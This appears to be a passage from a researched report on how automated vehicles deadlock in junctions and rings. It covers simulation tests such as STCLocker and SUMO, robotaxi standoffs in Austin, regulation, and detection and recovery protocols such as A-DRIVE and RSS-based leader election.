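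OpenRing's limit on flow would hardly matter on such streets. A car takes about 4.3 seconds to drive a 60 m lane at 50 km/h, and the lane holds ten cars, so the limit is about 2.3 cars a second. Cars that follow one another two seconds apart reach a flow of only 0.5 cars a second.

The delay of free places matters much more, because human drivers start one after another. If each needs about a second to follow the car ahead, a gap takes about ten seconds to move back through a queue of ten. In the ring formula, this is a delay of about 23 steps, and the best number of cars on the city block with 40 places is about 13. This is a rough calculation with a model made for AGVs, but it suggests that a block could hold far more cars than is best for flow long before the check first refused one.

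According to Dailisan and colleagues, the flow through a whole network also rises up to a critical number of vehicles and then falls, so cities can keep traffic moving by limiting the number of vehicles in an area. Zurich does this by holding traffic back at the edge of its inner city, a method called perimeter control. Dailisan and colleagues simulated an irregular network under the heaviest demand and found a median delay of 114 seconds when only the eight most central junctions became roundabouts, against 164 seconds when all 16 did. They think that the signals at the other eight probably worked like perimeter control. Limiting the number of vehicles doesn't require knowing where each car is going, but it does not prevent a ring from closing around one block inside the area.

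### What OpenRing leaves out

The guarantees cover the floor as a whole, not each vehicle. In the example, X waits as long as the ring holds seven vehicles that are all going on. These vehicles eventually leave, but others may enter at other crossings and take their places before X can. Lin and colleagues write that limiting every wait would require OpenRing to have a fair rule for when a planned order has lapsed.

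OpenRing also depends on a single coordinator that decides one move at a time. Suppose the ring has two free places, one on segment 2 and one on segment 4, and two separate coordinators each check a vehicle from outside at the same moment. One vehicle would enter segment 2 and the other segment 4. The trail from segment 2 ends at the free place on segment 4, and the trail from segment 4 ends at the free place on segment 2. Both checks pass, so both vehicles enter and fill the ring. A city with a computer at each junction would face this problem. Lin and colleagues leave a version without a central coordinator to future work. They tested the loss of the planner but not of the coordinator.

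The model covers two-way aisles with a lane for each direction, and lane changes at fixed points. It does not cover a single lane that vehicles use in both directions, so the guarantee does not apply to a long single-lane road where two cars meet head-on, or to any street narrowed to one lane by parked cars.

Laws on keeping junctions clear on public roads require drivers to check only one segment ahead. In *Box junctions*, The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, gives roughly the rule that the AGVs followed when they went in order of arrival without a local check. Every such run on the two smaller grids deadlocked. That rate does not apply to towns, because the AGV segments were much shorter than most streets and the vehicles could not change their plans. But the runs show that vehicles can all obey a keep-clear rule and still block one another in a ring.

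The Highway Code also allows a driver turning right to wait in the box if only oncoming traffic or other vehicles waiting to turn right block the way. OpenRing's proofs exclude this, because a vehicle that has passed its stop line must be able to drive on without stopping.

Automated cars can break the same assumption. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the same city. OpenRing guarantees progress only after disturbances have ended, and a car with an empty battery remains a disturbance until somebody moves it. The check would still keep other vehicles from closing a ring, but the queue behind the stranded car would have to wait.

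## Do current driving systems deadlock in tests and on the road?

Driving systems deadlock in simulation when several cars run the same software, and in autumn 2026 people in Austin, Texas, photographed and filmed robotaxis from different companies blocking one another. The larger robotaxi blockages of 2025 and 2026 seem to have had other causes. Deadlock is hard to identify both in simulation and on the road, because a stationary car looks the same whatever it is waiting for.

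### A search for deadlocks

Few test scenarios produce a deadlock by chance, because it requires several cars to need the same piece of road at the same moment. Cheng and colleagues designed STCLocker to find scenarios that do. A scenario gives each car a starting point, a destination and a start time. STCLocker runs it in the CARLA simulator and checks whether any cars ended up waiting for one another in a circle. If none did, it changes the scenario and tries again.

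Driving software does not report which car it is waiting for, so STCLocker infers the arrows of the wait-for graph from the cars' movements. It predicts each car's path from its recent motion. It then draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has stayed below 0.01 m/s for five seconds and the path predicted for A just before it stopped overlaps the path predicted for B in both place and time.

STCLocker also scores how close each failed attempt came to a deadlock. Half of the score depends on how often the cars' paths cross, and half on how close two cars came to meeting at a crossing point, measured by the gap between their arrival times plus their speeds there. STCLocker keeps a new scenario for further changes only if it scores better than the one it came from.

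STCLocker usually changes the cars' start times. If one car reaches a crossing point after 14 seconds and another after 20, it starts the first three seconds later and the second three seconds earlier, so that both should arrive after 17 seconds. It can also add cars whose routes cross the others, up to about six cars in total.

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems in a simulator, on maps of a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach is a neural network trained by trial and error, and OpenCDA consists of hand-written modules that let cars exchange messages and cooperate. Both received exact positions from the simulator, so misread camera images could not cause a deadlock.

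For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also tested randomly generated scenarios and DoppelTest, an earlier tool that searches for safety violations among several automated cars. They applied the same deadlock check to all three methods, then watched the recordings to confirm each case. Each method had two hours per map, and they repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the average number of deadlocks for the four maps combined.

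| Method | Roach, flagged | Roach, confirmed | OpenCDA, flagged | OpenCDA, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged more than three times as many deadlocks as either random testing or DoppelTest, but its advantage varied by driving system. It found nearly nine times as many confirmed deadlocks as random testing on Roach and about 1.7 times as many as DoppelTest on OpenCDA.

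STCLocker flagged fewer deadlocks for Roach than for OpenCDA, and Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that Roach cooperates better. But the two systems had almost equal numbers of confirmed deadlocks in the STCLocker tests. The random tests support the conclusion better, with four times as many confirmed deadlocks for OpenCDA as for Roach.

Random tests also come closest to showing how often deadlocks occur when the tests aren't searching for them. A random scenario took about 57 seconds, so two hours on each of four maps allow roughly 500 scenarios if they run one at a time. On that estimate, about 1% of random scenarios deadlocked with Roach and 4% with OpenCDA. These rates don't apply to roads, because every scenario puts several automated cars into one small area.

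#### What the cars were waiting for

In two examples, cars deadlocked over the order in which they should go. In the first, a Roach car turning right and another going straight on both stopped as they approached the same point. In the second, an OpenCDA example on the motorway merge, one car slowed down to join a platoon (a group of cars driving close together) while the platoon's leader slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

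OpenCDA deadlocked even though its cars could communicate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its cooperation rules generalise poorly and are sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. As at junctions without a coordinator, messages help only if all the cars use them to settle on the same order.

Timing mattered more than route layout. When Cheng and colleagues stopped adjusting start times, the number of flagged deadlocks fell from 65 to 37 for Roach and from 123 to 99 for OpenCDA. When they removed the route changes instead, it fell to 46 for Roach and 115 for OpenCDA.

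The roundabout produced the fewest confirmed deadlocks, 7 for Roach and 4 for OpenCDA, but according to Cheng and colleagues, both systems handle roundabouts poorly and tend to get stuck or into danger for other reasons. Six cars are also too few to fill most roundabouts, so the tests hardly cover deadlocks caused by a full ring.

#### How far to trust the detector

The reviewers rejected about half of the cases STCLocker flagged, either because it had predicted a path wrongly or because the waiting was not a real deadlock. Its wait-for check was right in 68% of cases for Roach and 40% for OpenCDA. A simple timer that flags any car standing too long was right in 46% and 20%, respectively.

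Five seconds is also a short wait, and human reviewers can rule out false alarms only up to the end of the recording. All the automated cars in a scenario ran the same software, and STCLocker kept the scripted traffic away from the places where their paths crossed. The tests therefore cover how a system handles copies of itself, but not human drivers or a competitor's cars.

### Other tests with several automated cars

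Newer test tools can run several automated cars at once, but most look for collisions. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a platform that connects 12 driving systems to the CARLA simulator. In a demonstration, three cars run by the same system deadlocked, but the paper gives no counts and leaves systematic comparisons to later work. Another car stood still for a long time because its software had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. This was a stall rather than a deadlock, and a test with only one automated car can also find it.

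Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, show why tests need more than one automated car. In their example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but when a second automated car replaces that vehicle, with the same starting point and destination, the two collide because each reacts to the other. Their tool, EVITA, searches for scenarios in which a few cars make one another change their plans as often and in as many ways as possible. They tested it with Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system, and with a research planner called FrenetiX. The search rewards changes of plan, so it does not specifically look for standstills.

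*VehicleArena* (2026) placed independent agents in one simulated city and found that the driving policies it evaluated can reduce the share of other vehicles that reach their destinations. A deadlock could show up in this kind of test as a lower arrival rate, but ordinary congestion also lowers arrival rates.

Carmakers may have little reason to investigate deadlock further. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, discussed 17 papers on testing with 21 practitioners at one car company. Only one of the methods, STCLocker, was aimed at deadlock. The practitioners considered its scenarios less critical than collisions and not a current priority, although they thought it might become more relevant with many automated vehicles in one place. This is the view of a single company, and deadlock is a smaller risk for a firm that sells individual cars than for one that runs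 a fleet in a single city.

### Simulators that remove stuck vehicles

Studies of traffic flow often use SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center that can model a whole city. By default, SUMO breaks deadlocks by itself. When a vehicle at the front of a queue before a junction has moved at less than 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, the simulator assumes that it is in gridlock and "teleports" it:

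1. If the next street on its route has room, SUMO puts the vehicle there.
2. If not, SUMO holds the vehicle outside the network for as long as it would take to drive that street at the average speed, then tries the street after it.
3. If this continues to the end of the route, SUMO deletes the vehicle.

Teleporting removes one of the four conditions for deadlock, because it takes road space away from the vehicle that holds it. A ring of full streets that would otherwise stay blocked reopens after five minutes and appears in the results as a delay. For example, if ten deadlocks of four cars each occur among 10,000 trips and each lasts 300 seconds, the 40 cars lose 12,000 seconds, which adds 1.2 seconds to the average trip. The cars behind them add more, but average travel times alone would not show that a deadlock had occurred. The rule also helps bad control methods more than good ones, since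 a method that causes more deadlocks has more of them cleared.

SUMO's documentation calls gridlock "rather common in congested simulation scenarios". The simulator prints a warning with a reason for each teleport, such as "jam" if there is no space on the next street. One type of output counts teleports, but the record of vehicle positions omits vehicles while they are teleporting. Setting a negative time limit turns off teleporting for gridlock.

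*InTAS* (2020), a 24-hour model of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, keeps the 300-second setting. It also lets vehicles ignore one that has blocked a junction for 15 seconds, because such blockages led to unrealistic jams. *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) describes a gridlock across four junctions that lasts from one signal cycle to the next. It has SUMO teleport vehicles after three full cycles, on the grounds that real drivers eventually find a way round.

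That is a reasonable model of human drivers, but it assumes an ability that designers may not have given automated vehicles. A deadlock test should examine whether the vehicles have it. *On Urban Traffic Flow Benefits of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) avoids the problem by setting the limit to 3,601 seconds in a 3,600-second simulation. Stuck vehicles then remain visible, provided that the analysis counts vehicles that never arrive and doesn't only average over completed trips.

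Users who switch off teleporting see the deadlocks described in earlier sections. A SUMO mailing list user saw vehicles stop permanently at several roundabouts. The reply, *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), explains that SUMO had not recognised one of them as a roundabout because a cycle path crossed the ring. Entering vehicles therefore had priority, which "swiftly causes deadlock". In *Deadlock in the Junction*, Soni describes four streams of simulated traffic blocking one another in the middle of a junction while all four exits were empty, and asks for a remedy other than teleporting.

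The simulations by Cai and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues avoid this weakness because both groups reported deadlocks directly. If a study reports only travel times or throughput, readers can't take it as evidence that traffic kept moving unless it also states its teleport setting and the number of teleports.

### Robotaxis that blocked one another

The clearest road case comes from Austin in late October 2026. A video showed three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. The fullest account is a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). According to its title, none of the three gave way. The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on, and the Cybercab got stuck with them. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and repeated moves back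 and forth did not clear the street.

Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls this the first such encounter among three robotaxis on film, after earlier "duels" between two.

The Waymo and the Zoox were in the same position as the two cars on the single-lane road. But at least one of the three vehicles could reverse, so the cars' positions did not make the blockage permanent. The Chinese report blames driving programs that cannot negotiate with one another, which is plausible but is the writer's interpretation. The report does not include a statement from the companies or mention how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

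A second Austin case began with a driving error. On 3 November 2026, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab, posted a photograph of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it. He said the Waymo had turned right at the lights into the wrong lane as another Waymo came up behind the Cybercab (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

The Cybercab and the Waymo in front of it were waiting for each other, forming a circular wait between two cars. The Waymo behind was only queuing, but it kept the Cybercab from backing up. The quickest way out was for the Waymo in front, which was in the wrong lane, to reverse if the road behind it was clear. The only source is the passenger's account, which does not explain why the Waymo was in that lane and includes no company statement.

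Such meetings will become more frequent as fleets grow. Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 vehicles in Texas by late October, according to Alvarez, and Waymo's Austin fleet has about 250, according to the Chinese report. If two companies in one city both double their fleets, their cars will meet about four times as often. Nobody has published a count of standoffs, so their rate can't be compared with that of human drivers.

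### Blockages with other causes

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge in a traffic jam as crowds left the fireworks. They stopped in the road, some in the middle of intersections. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach the cars and remove them. Letting cars through in a different order would not have helped, since the stopped cars had no charge. Queues may also have formed closed loops around some city blocks, but the report does not discuss this.

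Dark signals turn a junction into an all-way stop, which can lead to a deadlock over who goes first. Waymo gave a different reason for its cars stopping in intersections during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers. By that account, each car was waiting for remote staff rather than for another car, and the cars behind it were queuing. A staff shortage can still stop many cars of one fleet at once, which looks much like a deadlock from the street.

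In a video posted on 20 May 2026, two Waymos stand at a traffic light through ten green phases until the driver behind them calls the emergency number. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* puts the wait at 50 minutes. The cars may have stalled separately, or one may have been waiting for the other. The video does not show which, and finding out would require the cars' records.

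Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 for a software update because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Earlier that month, California had banned them from its freeways, partly because one had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan does not describe any cars blocking one another, but the fault is relevant to deadlock because police usually clear a locked junction by directing traffic by hand, which works only if the cars obey the officer.

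### Duties not to obstruct traffic

Regulators have paid most attention to driverless cars that obstruct emergency services. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA pressed developers to deal with cars that block fire engines and ambulances, as Leong (2026) reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. A duty of this kind would cover obstruction from any cause, including deadlock.

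Motor1 raises the question of who gets the ticket when a driverless car obstructs traffic. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. It also requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area when emergency officials ask. This requirement is close to a duty on a whole fleet, but it applies only after officials have noticed a problem.

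Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, allows a vehicle to count as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car that waits indefinitely at an empty crossing might pass both the safety and legality tests, unless a court treated this as obstruction.

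UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping covers motorway-type roads, so it does not apply to junctions. Negotiators also prepared a general regulation for automated driving, with adoption planned for 2026.

The British test and the Californian notices apply to one vehicle at a time, which limits their use against deadlock. California's rule against entering a junction without room to leave it applies to driverless cars too. If one stops in the junction because its exit is full, the police can send a notice. But when forty cars deadlock round a block, as in the earlier example, the front cars are waiting correctly at their lines, so there is no offence to report.

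## How can vehicles detect a deadlock and get out of it?

Vehicles can detect a deadlock by finding a cycle in the wait-for graph. They can end it by agreeing on one vehicle to go out of turn, back up or take another route. Both steps are difficult in traffic because no vehicle has the whole graph. A car's software records which vehicle the car is waiting for, but it has to infer why that vehicle is stopped.

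A vehicle blocking the car may be parked, broken down or waiting for the car to move. If it is parked or broken down, the car should drive round it or choose another street. If it is waiting, one of the two has to go first. A car that mistakes a parked van for a waiting one may stay behind it indefinitely, while the opposite mistake may lead the car to pull out just as the other vehicle sets off. How long a vehicle has been stationary is a poor guide on its own, as the false alarms in the STCLocker tests showed. Cars with radios can remove much of the doubt by reporting what they are doing.

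### A-DRIVE: choosing who backs up

Aoki and Rajkumar designed their protocol for deadlocks that arise even when a junction's rules are sound, and they divide these into two classes. Deadlocks due to system failure come from faults in control, radio, clocks or positioning. For example, a car may overshoot its stop line and block the oncoming car it is waiting for. Where no line is painted, each car computes a virtual one, and it may have to move back if the oncoming vehicle turns out to be large. Deadlocks due to a large intersection include the earlier example of two cars meeting on a long single-track lane.

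Connected cars add five items to the safety messages they broadcast ten times a second:

- the car's state, such as waiting, crossing, in deadlock or yielding
- whether the car's software places it inside the shared stretch of road
- its yielding cost, a number that is higher the harder it is for the car to back up
- a random number
- a flag that shows whether a human driver is involved

When the messages, the map and the sensors show that cars are waiting for one another, three rules determine who goes first. A car inside the shared stretch has priority over a car outside it. Among cars inside, the one with the highest yielding cost goes first and the others back up. Among cars outside, the random numbers determine the order. The first rule resolves the case of the overshot line, because the software of the car that overshot still places it outside. That car reverses and the other drives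 on.

The yielding cost is *χ* = *s* × *D* + *t* × *N*, where *D* is the distance to the nearest passing place or to the entrance, *N* is the number of cars behind, and *s* and *t* are adjustable weights. Suppose car A has 40 m to reverse and two followers, while car B has 15 m and none. If *s* is 1 per metre and *t* is 20 per follower, *χ* is 80 for A and 15 for B, so B backs up. If B had to reverse 90 m, its *χ* would be 90, and A and its followers would have to back up instead.

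If a human driver is in the deadlock, the cars use waiting time to express their cost, *χ*. When one connected car detects a human driver, its neighbours set the flag too, so they all switch to this method. Each car waits for *a* × *χ* plus a small random time before reversing. Sensors can detect a follower but cannot count the queue, so *N* is 1 if there is a follower and 0 if there is not. If *a* is 0.2 seconds, B reverses after about 3 seconds, while A would wait about 12. A human driver facing B can see it reverse and needs no message.

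This version's only remedy is for cars to back away, which suits a single-track lane better than an empty crossing. When four cars are waiting at their stop lines, one of them needs to set off, but under the waiting-time rule they back away one by one until the last can go.

Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a two-lane road with one lane closed for 10 to 100 m and 200 to 800 vehicles an hour coming from each side. They compared A-DRIVE with a protocol in which the car on the lower-priority lane always backed up, even if it had almost reached the far end. The two protocols performed about equally in light traffic. In heavier traffic, A-DRIVE caused less delay, both on average and for the worst-affected car, because the other protocol sometimes made cars back out several times.

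The simulation shows that it matters which car reverses. It provides little evidence on whether letting cars deadlock is a good idea, because both protocols allowed it. The radios reached 400 m, so cars could usually have agreed on who would go first before either entered a 100 m stretch. All the cars were automated, and they used the waiting-time method only when messages were lost, so its effect on human drivers remains untested.

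### Adding a deadlock check to rules about blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules about blame mentioned earlier, sets the distance a car must keep from another so that it can always stop in time. A stationary car keeps that distance, so four cars that each yield to the next can wait forever without breaking the rules. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues explain in *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* (2024) that RSS ignores how the other cars interact and therefore cannot be used to detect that the cars are waiting in a circle. The rules are also hard to apply at junctions and merges, because they define distances along and across a lane.

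Khayatian and colleagues base the rules on the cars' planned paths instead and add a search for deadlocks:

1. Every 0.1 seconds, each car broadcasts its position, its speed and its path for roughly the next 70 m.
2. Wherever its path comes close to another car's, it marks a conflict zone. The car that will arrive there earlier has priority.
3. Each car draws arrows only for its own conflicts and broadcasts this partial graph.
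4. Each car combines the partial graphs it receives into a complete one and searches it for cycles.
5. If there is a cycle, the cars in it make a leader of the one with the lowest average arrival time at its conflict zones. The leader gets priority in all of them. The cars repeat this until no cycle is left.

Sharing the work saves computation. Among 20 cars there are 190 pairs, but each car has to check only the 19 that include itself.

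The car without priority must keep far enough back to stop even if the other car brakes to a halt inside the zone. For a car at speed *v*, the stopping distance is *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*), where *ρ* is the delay before it reacts, *a* its acceleration during that delay and *b* its braking rate. At 10 m/s, with the simulated values of *ρ* = 0.2 s, *a* = 5 m/s² and *b* = 8 m/s², the distance is 9.7 m. The car needs another 5 m because the method measures from the centres of the cars.

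An example from the paper has three cars and three conflict zones:

| Zone | Arrives first | Arrives second | Who yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car A, at time 2 | Car C, at time 12 | C to A |
| 2 | Car B, at time 3 | Car A, at time 8 | A to B |
| 3 | Car C, at time 5 | Car B, at time 11 | B to C |

Car A yields to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. The average arrival times are 5 for A, 7 for B and 8.5 for C. A is the earliest, so it becomes the leader and B now yields to A in zone 2. The cars then pass in the order A, C, B.

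But the cycle in this example is harmless if the cars have room to stand between zones, because each car first reaches the zone where it has priority, as on the triangle of one-way roads. If the cars keep to their times and clear each zone within five time units, none of them even has to brake. Making A the leader forces B to wait at zone 2 from time 3 until A has passed, at time 8 or later. Removing every cycle rules out deadlocks of order but causes some unnecessary waiting.

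A tie-break also has to last long enough to work, because cars cannot change speed instantly and the same cycle may reappear in the next round, 0.1 seconds later. Khayatian and colleagues argue that the cars will choose the same leader again, since it drives on while the others slow down and their arrival times get later. If the leader stops, perhaps for a pedestrian, the cars choose another. If two cars have equal averages, the one with the lower identification number leads.

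The method works best while the deadlock is still forming. It calculates arrival time as distance divided by speed, which has no finite value for a car already stopped at its line, so stationary cars would need another way to choose a leader.

*Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules* (Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, 2021) described this reversal the wrong way round. It reversed the arrows that lead to the leader, which would make the leader yield to the cars that had been yielding to it. The 2024 version reverses the arrows that lead away from the leader.

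The deadlock test had one scenario, in which four cars approached a crossing at the same speed and from the same distance, all turning left. Without the deadlock search, all four stopped and stayed there, while with it they were all back at 10 m/s after 7 seconds. In a separate test with 20 cars on a street map, the average speed was 11.9 m/s, compared with 11.2 m/s for unconnected cars that used stop signs. That gain comes from cooperation in general, so it does not measure the value of the deadlock search.

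The method assumes that every message arrives within a fixed time and that every car reports honestly. If the chosen leader misses one of the partial graphs, it may find no cycle and keep yielding while the others slow down for it. A dishonest car could report a false path or speed to get priority. Khayatian and colleagues leave such faults to future work.

Nor can the method resolve a deadlock of space, where the leader would have nowhere to go.

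### Mixed traffic: positions and steering angles

Human drivers do not broadcast their plans, so a method for mixed traffic has to work from what others can measure. A Zhejiang University patent granted in May 2024, *Intersection deadlock identification method for mixed autonomous vehicles flow*, uses the position, speed and steering angle of every vehicle in a junction. Connected cars report all three. For human-driven cars, software estimates the steering angle with an extended Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of how a car moves.

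The software projects each vehicle's path ahead at its current steering angle. If another vehicle stands on that path, the software draws an arrow in a blockage graph from the blocked vehicle to the blocking one. A deadlock requires a cycle in this graph, but a cycle does not prove a deadlock, because the vehicles may have enough room to shuffle forward.

To check, the software picks one car in the cycle and calculates how far the others must move to let it out. Suppose car 1 needs 6 m to get past car 2. Car 2 then has to move 4 m, which requires car 3 to move 3 m and car 4 to move 2 m, and car 4 can move that far only if car 1 first advances 1.5 m. If car 1 has 2 m of free road, it can advance and the others can move out of its way. If it has only 1 m, the cars are in what the patent calls a weak deadlock.

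In a weak deadlock, the vehicles are stuck unless one of them changes its steering angle, while in a strong deadlock no steering angle helps. To find a strong deadlock, the software notes the range of steering angles for which each arrow in the graph holds, splits the graph by these ranges and tests each part. The patent's claims are inconsistent about the result. Under them, one deadlocked part proves a strong deadlock, but one free part proves that there is none. Only the second rule fits the definition, since a car that can steer out of the circle is not stuck.

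The arrows depend on where vehicles stand, so the software often does not have to guess what a driver intends. A parked car with clear road ahead has no outgoing arrow, so the chain ends there and the software reports no deadlock. A broken-down car with another vehicle across its front is harder to handle, because it looks like any other vehicle in the circle and the calculation relies on it moving.

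It is also hard to estimate a stationary car's steering angle. In the patent's model, a car's heading changes in proportion to its speed, so the heading of a car at rest stays the same whatever the angle of its front wheels. The estimate then depends on how the car moved before it stopped, and can be out of date because the driver may have turned the wheel since.

Hongsheng Qi, the patent's inventor, and colleagues added ways to avoid and resolve these deadlocks in *Deadlock detection, cooperative avoidance and recovery protocol for mixed autonomous vehicles* (Qi, Song et al., 2024, IET Intelligent Transport Systems), and tested the approach in the CARLA simulator. The automated cars avoid deadlocks by keeping chains of blocked vehicles from spilling back and loops from closing. They resolve a deadlock by changing their routes or moving backward and forward.

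The method detected deadlocks 13 seconds before they occurred and took about 6 seconds to undo an existing one. A car at 30 km/h covers 108 m in 13 seconds, so a warning that early leaves time to hold cars at their lines. Six seconds is enough for one car to back up a few metres, but hardly enough for a long queue.

Avoidance raised throughput by 35.7%, and recovery raised it by another 18%. The combined gain is about 60% if the recovery figure builds on the avoidance figure, or 54% if both use the same baseline. These gains are hard to apply to other junctions because a locked junction lets no vehicles through, so the result can depend on the length of the run. If traffic without the method locks halfway through a run, it loses half its throughput, but if it locks at the same point in a run twice as long, it loses three quarters.

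### Recovery or avoidance

Recovery lets in vehicles that an avoidance rule would hold back, but it reduces overall delay only if the cars can clear a deadlock quickly enough. Suppose one car in 200 sets off a deadlock that delays 20 cars. If clearing it takes 6 seconds, the delay averages 0.6 seconds per car, and an avoidance rule is worth having only if it adds less delay than that. If clearing it takes five minutes, the average is 30 seconds.

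The time needed to get out of a deadlock depends mainly on the space behind the cars. Any queue there has to reverse first, and an automated car cannot make human drivers do that. A-DRIVE's cost formula offers no solution when both sides have queues. Aoki and Rajkumar assume moderate traffic and enough room in the passing places.

The cars must also agree on who yields, using a method that doesn't produce another tie. Cars with identical timers all set off, or all reverse, at the same moment. Random waiting times make this unlikely but not impossible. If two cars each draw a random wait of up to 5 seconds and need half a second to notice that the other has moved, they start together in 19% of cases. If they draw again after a tie, they start together twice in a row in under 4% of cases. Identification numbers avoid repeated ties, but only among connected cars. With human drivers, a car can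 use a habit they already have, as in the Karlsruhe advice that the car from the right should go first.

A car that has to get out of a deadlock on its own needs a path that is both physically possible and legal. *Don't Get Stuck* (Baldini, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) combines a path-search algorithm with logical formulas that set escape from the deadlock as the goal and the traffic rules as constraints. The planner must therefore follow those rules, whereas a human driver might mount the kerb.

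Neither A-DRIVE nor the leader method would free the forty cars in the ring round a city block. The cars at the front are outside the junctions, so A-DRIVE would pick one of them at random, and the leader method would pick one by arrival time or number. In both cases the chosen car's exit lane would still be full, and only a new route would help.

Proofs that an avoidance rule prevents deadlock assume that vehicles stop where they should and that messages arrive. A-DRIVE's class of system failures consists of cases where those assumptions fail. A network with a proven avoidance rule would therefore still need a way to recover from a car that overshoots its stop line.

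### Remote help

Robotaxi companies also rely on remote staff who can advise a stuck car. This suits unusual situations, of which there are many. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The number of operators limits this help when many cars stop at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. If 100 cars ask for help together and ten operators need three minutes for each, the last car waits half an hour. A deadlock can add unnecessary requests to the queue. In the deadlock around the city block, 36 of the 40 cars are behind others in their lanes and can't move whatever an operator decides, but each might still ask for help. An operator who could see the wait-for graph would deal with one of the front cars and ignore the rest.

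Remote staff can also direct only their own company's cars. In the Austin standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla, three teams would have had to agree on which car should reverse, unless one car could have cleared the street by itself.

Remote staff can do little about some failures. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to the city's traffic police, cited in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because the doors would not open or they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was unclear, and nothing suggests that the cars were waiting for one another. If a fault also cuts the connection to remote staff, or if the batteries are flat, as in the San Francisco jam that Trock described, somebody has to go to each car.
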